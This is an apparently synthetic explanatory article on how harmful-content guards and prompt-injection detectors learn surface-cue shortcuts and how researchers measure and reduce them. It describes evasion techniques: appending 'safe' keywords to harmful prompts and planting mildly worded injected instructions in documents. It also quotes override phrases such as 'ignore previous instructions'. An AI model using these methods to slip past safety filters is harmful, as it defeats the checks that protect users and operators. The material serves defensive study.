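# How harmful-content classifiers come to depend on surface cues, and what reduces the dependence

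## How a guard learns a surface cue, and how the dependence is measured

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents often use a second model, called a guard (also a guardrail or safeguard), alongside the one that answers. The guard is a classifier that labels a text harmful or harmless. If it flags a user's prompt, the company can refuse before the main model produces anything. If it flags a response, the company can withhold that response.

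Guards miss some harmful text and block some harmless text, and one fault in training can cause both errors. If a certain word appears in most of the harmful prompts in a guard's training data and few of the harmless ones, the guard may learn to treat the word as the sign of harm. It would then block a chemistry teacher who uses the word and pass an attacker who avoids it. Such a word is a surface cue, a feature of how a text is written that does not itself determine whether the text is harmful. Stock phrases, formats, languages and positions within a prompt can also be cues. A shortcut is a learned rule that predicts the label from a cue because the two occurred together in the training data. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which argued that many separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem.

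### What a guard labels, and what developers train it on

The correct label depends on whether the guard is labeling a prompt or a response. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of Google guards, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, that have separate instructions for the two cases. For a prompt, the guard checks whether the user's text contains harmful content or tries to elicit it. For a response, it checks whether the chatbot produced such content, and uses the prompt only as context.

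Other guards judge the prompt and response together. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard from the Allen Institute for AI, returns three verdicts: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "How to kill a Python process?" to show why the refusal verdict is needed. A model that needlessly refuses and a model that explains the command both produce harmless text, so both responses would get the same harm label.

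Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) is a general language model fine-tuned on labelled conversations to generate its verdict as text. Llama Guard 3, a later version with 8 billion parameters, follows the same template. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports that nearly every guard since does too. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes in three sizes up to 8 billion parameters and supports 119 languages and dialects. It has a third label, "controversial", for texts that reasonable policies would classify differently.

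The text that developers train these guards on is mostly synthetic, because real conversations contain few harmful examples and raise privacy problems. WildGuard's training set contains 86,759 of the roughly 92,000 labelled examples in WildGuardMix, a public collection. Language models wrote about 87 percent of the training set. GPT-4 labelled the generated prompts and responses, and human annotators who checked 500 items agreed with 92 percent of its labels for prompt harm and 82 percent for response harm. For ShieldGemma, Google's team generated 120,000 synthetic examples, added 14,000 from an existing dataset, and selected 10,500 for training, each labelled by majority vote of three people. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a collection of more than 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples. The Qwen team had several of its own models vote on labels for the samples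 that had none.

Synthetic text is cheap to produce and covers many topics, but a language model that writes thousands of harmful requests tends to phrase them similarly. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) observed in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that harmless prompts in WildGuard's training data are typically phrased as questions and harmful ones as commands.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

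A guard's label usually comes from a score. ShieldGemma, for example, is asked whether a text violates a policy and must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No". In its simplest form, the score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" divided by the total probability it gives to "Yes" and "No". The operator picks a threshold, and the guard flags everything that scores above it.

Take an invented guard and a test set of 100 harmful and 900 harmless prompts:

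| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 0.71 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and a miss is a harmful item that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R).

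Most guard developers report F1, but the same F1 can come from very different error rates. In the table, the guard has the same F1 at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, yet at 0.8 it misses twice as many harmful prompts and blocks a fifth as many harmless ones. F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test set. With 500 of each, the same guard at 0.5 would score 0.86. Na argues for a measure closer to practice, the guard's recall at a fixed false-positive rate small enough for users to tolerate.

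Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as harmful, and a loose mode, which counts them as harmless. On Aegis, a public test set, the largest version has an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, loose mode does better, with 82.8 compared to 68.9 in strict mode. The team's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each test set, but an operator has to choose a mode before knowing what users will type. In the same comparison, WildGuard averages 85.8 and Llama Guard 3 averages 79.4, each with a single setting.

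### Why training rewards the shortcut

The problem is older than guards for language models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had rated as toxic or not. It gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The classifier had learned a real pattern in the training data, where the word "gay" occurred in 3 percent of the toxic comments and 0.5 percent of comments overall. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set drawn from the same source, more than half of the comments with the word were toxic.

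Ordinary training produces this result. For each example, the guard assigns a probability to "harmful". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, and training adjusts the guard's parameters to lower the average loss. For example, half the texts in a dataset might be harmful, with a cue that appears in 90 percent of the harmful texts and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Early in training, the guard might be able to make only a rough estimate of the writer's intent, which matches the label 70 percent of the time.

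A guard that uses neither signal has an average loss of 1 bit. The best use of the rough estimate alone lowers the loss to 0.88 bits, and the best use of the cue alone lowers it to 0.47. The cue reduces the loss further and faster. Once the guard relies on the cue, it labels nine examples in ten correctly, and those examples contribute little to further learning. Only the exceptions, harmful texts without the cue and harmless texts with it, still train the guard to detect intent. When exceptions are scarce, this training is weak, or as Dixon and colleagues put it, the model has "no error signal" that would require the finer distinction.

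They added exceptions to the training data: 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity words and were assumed to be non-toxic. They then measured the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random non-toxic one. On test sentences built around identity words, this probability rose from 0.952 to 0.960, whereas adding the same number of randomly chosen passages lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The gain is small, but the comparison with random passages indicates that it came from the exceptions rather than from the extra data.

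Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the general condition in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They studied language models fine-tuned to reject injected instructions, meaning text planted in a prompt or document to override what the developer asked for. A shortcut becomes attractive, on their account, when

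I(cue; label) ≫ I(intent; label).

In the invented data above, the cue gives 0.53 bits of information about the label, and the rough estimate of intent gives 0.12 bits. Each lowers the loss by exactly that amount.

The right-hand side of the inequality must refer to the intent that this model can extract at this stage of training. If it referred to the writer's actual intent, the inequality could never hold in data whose labels record that intent faithfully, because intent would determine the label and no cue could be more informative. The intent a model can extract depends on the model as well as the data, so nobody can measure it from the dataset alone.

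The condition also leaves out how easy a feature is to learn. Two features that both predict the label perfectly carry equal information, but work on image classifiers reviewed in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) indicates that networks tend to use the easier one, such as the background instead of the object. A single word is easier for a guard to detect than a purpose spread over three sentences. Finally, the inequality treats the cue and intent as alternatives, but a guard can combine them. A cue that carries less information than intent can still gain weight if it helps on texts where the guard estimates intent poorly.

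### When is a cue spurious?

Which cues a guard should ignore is a separate question. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took the strictest position. They argued that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label by itself, so texts containing the word should divide evenly between the labels. "Amazing" occurs mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences and does not decide on the word alone. They attributed any departure from the even split to how people wrote and collected the data.

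Gardner and colleagues have a simple model of how such traces arise. In terms of a guard, someone draws texts from a perfectly balanced source but discards a fraction r of the harmless texts that contain a given word. Among the remaining texts with the word, the harmful share is then 1/(2 − r). Discarding half of the harmless ones makes it two thirds, and discarding nine tenths makes it 91 percent. More data from the same process doesn't change the share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect. By a common statistical standard, a word seen 100 times needs a share of about 60 percent to count as an artifact, while a word seen 10,000 times needs only 51 percent. Models do pick up these slight imbalances. When Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its probability for the label "entailment" averaged 14.7 percentage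 points higher on the words most tied to that label than on the words least tied to it.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that a word can be informative without being spurious. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review, but "pizza" does so because the reviewers happen to like pizza. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only the link with "pizza" is spurious in a worrying sense, since other reviewers may dislike pizza but few will use "amazing" as a complaint.

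Eisenstein also constructed the opposite case. If writers negate exactly half of their adjectives ("is great", "isn't disappointing", "is disappointing", "isn't great"), "great" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews and so meets Gardner's standard, but swapping it for "disappointing" still changes the meaning of a sentence. Real language is almost never this balanced, so nearly every word will be informative to some degree, and identifying the dangerous correlations takes knowledge of the task.

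The word "bomb" is a good test of the two views. Gardner's argument fits it well up to a point, because "bomb" occurs in questions about bath bombs, failed comedies and the Second World War, and its share of harmful texts in a training set reflects choices by whoever built the set. When the Qwen team synthesized prompts about explosives, it instructed a language model to include words such as "bomb" and "TNT". The team also generated pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" to keep the guard from associating irrelevant words with harm. "Make" appears in both prompts and so doesn't help distinguish them, but "bomb" appears only in the harmful one, so a guard that flagged every text with "bomb" would label both correctly. Training on harmless prompts that contain "bomb" would penalize that rule. WildGuard's training data include harmless prompts of this general kind, made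 to resemble unsafe ones or to touch on sensitive topics, but only about 6,000 of these are plainly worded, compared with some 16,500 plainly worded harmful items.

But the word also matters to the correct verdict. Replacing "bomb" with "cake" in "How do I make a bomb?" makes the request harmless, so a good guard must give "bomb" some weight. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines two measures of how a feature relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it produces the label. In requests for instructions, "bomb" is often necessary for the verdict "harmful" but seldom sufficient. A film director's name in a review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the review's label.

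Eisenstein's criterion is therefore better for judging a guard, while Gardner's is more useful as a warning to the people who assemble the guard's data. A guard's output should not change with a cue that is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, such as a blank line or a polite opening. It can respond to a word like "bomb", but that word alone should not be enough for it to flag a text.

### Edits that test for dependence

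Statistics on a guard's verdicts cannot show whether it relies on a surface cue. If 80 of 100 test prompts containing "bomb" are harmful, and 10 of 100 prompts without the word are, a perfect guard flags 80 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Its verdicts correlate strongly with the word even though it uses no shortcut. To find out whether the word itself affects the verdict, a tester has to change the word and keep the rest of the text the same.

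Take the harmless question "How do I make a bath bomb at home?"

| Test | Text after the edit | Correct verdict | What the result indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue ablation | How do I make a bath fizzer at home? | Harmless | A flip points to dependence on "bomb" |
| Label-preserving edit | What is an easy way of making a bath bomb in my kitchen? | Harmless | A flip points to dependence on phrasing |
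| Placebo edit | The original with a space after the question mark | Harmless | A flip points to general instability |
| Matched pair | How do I make a pipe bomb at home? | Harmful | The same verdict on both means that the guard fails to separate them |

A cue ablation removes, inserts or replaces one cue. It may or may not be a label-preserving edit, which is a change of wording or format that leaves the correct verdict the same. Replacing "bath bomb" with "bath fizzer" preserves the label because both name the same object. Replacing "bomb" with "cake" in a request for explosives is also an ablation, but it changes the correct verdict, so a verdict flip (a change of label between the original and edited text) is correct there. A flip proves dependence on a surface cue only if the meaning relevant to harm stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues similarly conclude that deleting necessary features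 cannot test robustness, because the verdict ought to change.

Placebo edits measure how many verdicts flip by chance, since a score close to the threshold can cross it after a change as trivial as adding a trailing space. If a cue ablation flips 70 verdicts in 1,000 and a placebo edit flips 50, most of the apparent effect would have occurred without removing the cue. Li and colleagues used a stronger control for inserted words. They added a word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", to one copy of a harmless prompt, and a random technical term of similar length and part of speech to another. If rejections rise for the attack word but not for the random term, the presence of an odd word cannot explain the increase.

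If ablating a cue changes none of the guard's verdicts, the guard may still depend on that cue, because a second cue in the same text may be enough to produce the same verdict.

A guard that labels everything harmless passes every test based on label-preserving edits, because its verdict never changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore sets invariance tests, in which the verdict should stay the same, alongside sensitivity tests, in which a minimal change to the text should reverse it. A matched pair is a sensitivity test made of a harmful and a harmless text that share topic and vocabulary but differ in what the writer seeks. It also suits testing for dependence on a word like "bomb", because the word appears in both texts.

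In matched pairs, something else must change along with the label, and a guard may fail because of that change instead of the shared word. Joshi and colleagues measured how large this effect can be with two sets of sentence pairs. In both sets, the sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, but the second does not follow from the first. The same model was right on 93.6 percent of one set and 56.2 percent of the other, which required knowledge of grammar that its training data rarely exercised. A poor score on matched pairs can thus overstate how much a guard relies on the shared word.

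Developers also train on edited texts, and it matters how often the edits change the label. For ShieldGemma, Google's team swapped identity terms (such as one nationality for another) and kept the original label. Gardner and colleagues showed that, under strong independence assumptions, edits remove single-word artifacts in practice only if they change the label about half the time. They doubted that real edits could meet those assumptions. If edits always reverse the label, a word that appeared mostly in harmful texts can end up mostly in harmless ones among the edited texts.

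*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020; published 2021) combines many of these ideas in one hate-speech test suite. Its 29 tests draw on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests cover different expressions of hate, and 11 cover harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless case makes a minimal change to a hateful one, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". After five annotators checked every case, 3,728 remained.

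The team tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, a language model from Google, that the team had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets. On unseen tweets from their own collections, they had F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3, averaged over the two classes, but they classified only 36.0 and 48.5 percent of HateCheck's harmless cases correctly. On sentences of the form "No [group] deserves to die", they were right only 12.8 and 12.0 percent of the time. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 89.5 percent of the hateful cases but got only 3.8 percent of those negated sentences right. SiftNinja, the other commercial product, got 96.2 percent of them right because it flagged almost nothing. It caught only 9.0 percent of the hateful cases, but would have looked like the best of the four if the suite had included only harmless ones.

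*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages. Röttger and colleagues cautioned that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, not that it works well in general. They were also cautious about causes, because the tests cover only inputs and outputs. Still, the two BERT classifiers had the same architecture but were trained on different tweets, and they failed differently. One was right on 20.6 percent of neutral sentences such as "I live with two [group]", and the other on 58.7 percent.

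## Single words that decide the verdict: WildGuard and prompt-injection detectors

WildGuard's training data are public, so anyone can check which words go with which label. Tasawong and colleagues did so with a statistic called local mutual information (LMI). For a word w and a label y, it is

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y|w) / p(y) ).

The first factor, p(w, y), is the share of the data in which the word and the label occur together. The fraction inside the logarithm is the label's share among texts with the word, divided by its share among all texts. The logarithm is positive if the label is more common in texts with the word than overall, and negative if it is less common.

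Suppose a dataset has 500 harmful and 500 safe prompts, and "what" appears in 200 of the safe ones and 20 of the harmful ones. Of the 220 prompts with the word, 91 percent are safe. The LMI of "what" is 0.2 × ln(0.909/0.5), or about 0.120, for "safe" and 0.02 × ln(0.091/0.5), or about −0.034, for "harmful". If "detonator" appeared in ten harmful prompts and no safe ones, it would predict the label perfectly, but its LMI for "harmful" would be only 0.007. LMI favours common words, which is reasonable when looking for shortcuts because a rule about a common word lowers the training loss on many more examples.

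In WildGuard's data, the five words or symbols with the highest LMI for "safe" are "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". "Write", "Generate" and "Create" are associated with "harmful", as are function words such as "of" and "the". These associations reflect the data, where harmless prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands.

### Adding words to prompts

LMI describes only the data, so it cannot show that the guard uses these words. Tasawong and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on WildGuard and NemoGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard from NVIDIA, with separate word lists for each guard.

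In the first, they took the 100 words with the highest LMI for "harmful", drew between 1 and 100 of them at random, and gave the guard the string as a prompt. One such string was "controversial target from against:". The string contains no request, so they counted every "harmful" verdict as an error. Both guards generally made more of these errors as the strings grew longer, unlike with strings of random words.

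The fairness of this test is debatable, because the guard has to label a text unlike anything in its training data. A human moderator given eighty words like "controversial", "target" and "against" might also be suspicious, since attackers scramble requests to get them past filters. The random words control for the strangeness of the text but not for its subject matter. The experiment shows that words alone can be enough for a "harmful" verdict when the text contains nothing else to judge, but not that they would outweigh the meaning of an ordinary sentence.

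The second experiment is more convincing because the correct verdict is clear. Tasawong and colleagues appended words associated with "safe" to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a public benchmark. A request to shame a teenager in a blog post, for example, ended with "? I What How can game As". The request is still complete and harmful. Misses rose to 20 prompts (3 percent) for WildGuard and 135 (20 percent) for NemoGuard.

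Adding words multiplied misses by about three and a half in both guards. NemoGuard looks far more vulnerable because it missed more of these prompts to begin with, about 40 compared with WildGuard's 5, as estimated from their OR-Bench recall of 94.2 and 99.2 percent. The practical difference is still large, since an attacker gains about 95 extra prompts against NemoGuard and 15 against WildGuard.

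Tasawong and colleagues also compared WildGuard's errors on six benchmarks with the words in each. In WildGuard's training data, an average of 33 percent of the words in a safe prompt are on the "safe" list and 17 percent are on the "harmful" list. In harmless OR-Bench prompts, 15 percent are on the "safe" list and 30 percent are on the "harmful" list, and WildGuard's precision on that benchmark is only 39.9 percent. They attribute the low precision to the mismatch in keywords. But they used only the benchmark's hard subset of harmless prompts, so sensitive subject matter could explain some of the errors.

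Their figures for XSTest, a set of 450 hand-crafted prompts, show that although keywords shift WildGuard's verdicts, they don't determine them. XSTest's harmful prompts have 36 percent "safe" words, more than the safe prompts in WildGuard's training data, and only 14 percent "harmful" words. A guard that only counted keywords would miss most of these harmful prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5 percent.

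### Subtracting the score of the shuffled text

Tasawong and colleagues next tried to reduce the keywords' influence without retraining WildGuard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and ran the guard on the shuffled version too. They took that second score as an estimate of what the words contribute by themselves, and subtracted part of it:

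corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X).

Here f is the guard's output before conversion to a probability, and α sets the strength of the correction. The weight λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are on the relevant list.

In an invented example, suppose f is a single number that is positive when the guard classifies a prompt as harmful. A harmless request that begins with "Write" scores 0.8, and its shuffled version scores 3.0. With α = 1 and λ = 0.3, the corrected score is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the prompt passes. For an obviously harmful prompt with the same vocabulary, the score drops from 5.0 to 4.1, and the guard still blocks it. But a subtly harmful prompt that also scored 0.8 now passes.

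WildGuard's average results on the six benchmarks show this trade-off. Tasawong and colleagues corrected for the two word lists separately:

| Strength α | Recall, correcting for "harmful" words | Precision | Recall, correcting for "safe" words | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| 0.4 | 92.2% | 71.5% | 94.3% | 67.8% |
| 0.8 | 89.1% | 73.9% | 94.8% | 66.1% |
| 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 65.1% |

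At full strength, correcting for "harmful" words raises precision by 5.8 points and lowers recall by 7.3, which more than doubles the share of harmful prompts that get through, from 6.4 to 13.7 percent. F1 barely changes as the correction gets stronger, starting at 79.6, peaking at 80.8 and ending at 80.2.

An operator could also trade recall for precision by raising the threshold. Tasawong and colleagues did not directly compare the correction with a higher threshold, so the table cannot show whether the correction removes a shortcut or just makes the guard more lenient. However, they found that WildGuard assigns extremely high confidence to both right and wrong verdicts, which limits what a different threshold can achieve.

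The trade-off arises because the correction subtracts legitimate evidence about a prompt, such as "bomb" and "build", along with the influence of "Write" and "the". All of these words remain after the shuffling. The correction also requires a second run of the guard on every prompt and access to the training data, which many developers keep private. Tasawong and colleagues concluded that developers should deal with shortcuts during training. They tested only prompts, not responses, which have their own cues, such as refusal phrases.

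### Harmless prompts that contain "ignore"

Prompt-injection detectors are especially prone to keyword shortcuts. An injected instruction can be about anything, and "forward this email to the address below" is an attack in a web page but a routine request from a user. But collections of attacks are full of stock phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so a detector can do well on such data by learning the phrases.

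Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure the resulting false positives. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, 113 for each number, and Li and Liu reviewed all 339 by hand. A typical harmless use of a trigger word is a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning.

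They compared dedicated injection detectors with Llama Guard 3 and with GPT-4o, which they prompted to act as a detector:

| Detector | Flagged on NotInject | Flagged among ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
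| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that flags nothing scores 100 percent and one that flags everything scores zero. This makes it misleading to compare ProtectAI's accuracy of 57 percent to random guessing, as Li and Liu do. Llama Guard 3 has the best result on NotInject but catches few attacks of any kind.

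The difference between the first two columns is more informative. Prompt Guard, Deepset and Fmops also flagged most ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words can explain only part of their failure. ProtectAI's detector flagged three times as many NotInject prompts as ordinary ones, which is better evidence of a keyword shortcut.

The words that mislead these detectors have little effect on general guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard flagged 0.9 percent of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 2.7 percent of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0 and 3.5 percent, and Granite, another guard, flagged 1.8 and 10.6 percent.

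### How much depends on the word itself

NotInject prompts differ from ordinary ones in topic and style as well as in their trigger words. Shawn Li and colleagues designed a control using matched neutral terms, which would separate these effects. They report that the neutral terms did not raise rejections, but give no figures. One of the colleagues, Hao Li, is also one of InjecGuard's two authors.

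The NotInject paper's headline claim is that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50 percent. The figures behind it compare two different sets of prompts, ordinary harmless ones and the 113 NotInject prompts that each contain three trigger words rather than one.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Li and colleagues deleted the trigger words from the 113 prompts and ran five stand-alone filters again:

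| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged, three triggers | Same prompts, triggers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

For ProtectAI's filter, the trigger words account for about 30 of the 40 points that separate the NotInject prompts from ordinary ones. For LakeraGuard, they account for 11 of 49 points, and deleting them changed Deepset's verdict on a net of one prompt. Something else about these prompts must trigger LakeraGuard and Deepset. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, and the test had no control, such as deleting the same number of neutral words, to show how much that matters.

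LakeraGuard's result is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which it flagged only 12.4 percent of all the NotInject prompts. Even if every one of those errors fell among the prompts with three triggers, the rate for that group would have been 37 percent. LakeraGuard is a commercial product and may have changed between the studies. Both studies report 9.1 percent for ordinary prompts, so the later one may have reused the older number. If it did, the 49-point gap compares two versions of the product.

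### Retraining on the words that cause false alarms

Li and Liu tried to fix this problem with InjecGuard, the detector in the last row of the first NotInject table. They first trained a small language model on about 61,000 harmless prompts and 15,700 injections. They then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the model flagged had become a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of these tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch.

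The false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7 to 12.7 percent, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0 to 77.4 percent. Continuing to train the existing model on the new sentences lowered the false-positive rate only to 31.9 percent. A standard remedy from earlier research on shortcuts lowered it to 13.3 percent, almost as much as the full method did, but the share of attacks caught fell to 65.5 percent.

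Li and Liu also showed that a small amount of added data can create a shortcut. Before the repair, they added a few hundred generated attacks in formats such as CSV files and emails. The share of attacks the detector caught rose from 70.2 to 76.0 percent, but its false-positive rate on NotInject also rose, from 24.8 to 35.7 percent.

Li and Liu say that their method does not rely on any dataset built to measure such false positives. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the 1,000 training sentences and the NotInject test sentences, and both sets use one, two or three trigger words per sentence. The detector may have learned to recognise this kind of sentence as well as to discount the trigger words.

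The detector has since been renamed, and *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy 30.4 percent higher than that of the best existing model. The first version reported 30.8 percent. Both margins are relative. The original margin is a difference of about 20 percentage points, with the detector at 83.5 percent and the best open detector at 63.8 percent.

Newer evidence supports the worry about the test sentences. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors on 27,000 prompts and tested them on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They wrote 600 of these test prompts and selected another 872 by topic from public collections, including real chatbot conversations. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged 48 percent of the written prompts and 31 percent of the selected ones. Adding similar harmless examples to its training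 data nearly eliminated the false positives on the written prompts, but the rate on the selected prompts stayed far above their target of 10 percent.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, the detector was confidently wrong about 32 percent of all the harmless look-alikes, scoring them above 0.9. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false-positive rate on the selected prompts averaged 23 percent.

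Two of Shire and Kim's simpler models indicate how much of this comes from vocabulary. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs had an F1 of 0.966, so a detector can do well on ordinary test data with little understanding of the text. A fixed list of suspicious patterns caught only 3.5 percent of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23 percent of the harmless look-alikes. Shire and Kim call the shortcut explanation a hypothesis because they did not test it by changing individual words.

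A detector that depends on attack vocabulary should also miss attacks without it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which mildly worded instructions were planted in ordinary documents. These are real injections, but ProtectAI's detector gave them an average attack probability of 0.070, and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 gave them 0.005 and 0.003. Prompt Guard 2's scores rose with how harmful the instruction sounded and hardly changed with where it appeared. Prompt Guard 2 has a low false-positive rate, but Shire and Kim found that it caught only 37 percent of the injections in their ordinary test.

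### Position and formatting as cues

Some filters read a model's internal activations instead of the text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on these activations. The probe runs each time an AI agent has read tool output, such as an email or a web page, and sends suspicious cases to a slower second check.

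Evaluations usually take their harmless examples from other points in the same attacked conversations. These examples differ from the attacks in position and length as well as content. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position and length, without any of the text or activations. It ranked a random attack above a random harmless example 91 to 98 percent of the time, almost as often as the real probes did.

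Kale and Vishwanath then built fairer comparisons. They compared each attack with a clean twin, which is the same point in the same task without the injection, and with a look-alike, which is a harmless notice formatted like an attack. Across six models, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80 percent of the clean twins and 98 percent of the look-alikes, even in applications that were in their training data. After they added both kinds of example to the training data, along with attacks stripped of their formatting, the rates fell to 17 and 11 percent. The probes still caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent.

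The two additions mostly repaired different shortcuts. With the same classifier throughout, adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins from 57 to 22 percent but left those on look-alikes at 89 percent. Adding only the look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96 to 12 percent, but those on twins fell only to 37 percent. Each shortcut needed its own exceptions, so this repair works best for cues the developer has already identified. The repair is a form of matched-pair training, the method used to train the guard HaloGuard.

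The repair also made the probes miss more attacks written as plain text in applications they had not been trained on. At the default threshold, they flagged only 58 percent of these attacks, compared with 95 percent for probes trained in the usual way. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it.

Probes for harmful prompts can have a similar weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing lexical cues lowered the same ranking measure from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information left would score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means the ranking was almost completely reversed, and the edit must have done more than remove information. The result shows that the probe depended strongly on words, but not that it detected nothing else.

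### Models fine-tuned to resist injection

Some developers train the answering model itself to ignore injected instructions. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate fields of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instruction field. SecAlign builds on this by training the model on pairs of desirable and undesirable responses. When Li and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 and Mistral models, trigger words had a smaller and less consistent effect than on some of the stand-alone filters.

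On the 113 prompts with three trigger words, the undefended Llama model wrongly identified 7.1 percent as injections, compared with 12.4 percent after StruQ training and 15.9 percent after SecAlign training. For Mistral, the rate was 2.7 percent without a defence, 15.0 percent with StruQ and zero with SecAlign. The StruQ version of Mistral also flagged 11.0 percent of ordinary harmless prompts, so most of its errors probably have little to do with trigger words. The models had to say whether a prompt was an injection, which StruQ and SecAlign don't train them to do, so the results may not predict how often they would refuse to answer such prompts.

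Position had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the output contained no recognisable answer to each. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

| Model | No answer to first question | No answer to second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
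| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The outcomes that Li and colleagues call refusals include empty and unreadable answers. The Llama results also have a simpler explanation than a learned suspicion of later text. The prompt for those models put the second question in a separate "input" field, the kind that these defences reserve for data, so a model that ignored the question was doing what its developers had trained it to do.

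The Mistral prompt had both questions in the instruction field, so its results are better evidence of a position shortcut. A follow-up test with five questions per prompt supports these results. The undefended Mistral model kept answering through all five questions, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

Li and colleagues also claim that the defended models do worse on topics missing from their defence training. Average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6 to 12.8 percent for Llama with StruQ, and from 23.3 to 10.1 percent for Mistral with SecAlign. But they did not test any familiar topics, so fine-tuning could have lowered accuracy on those too.

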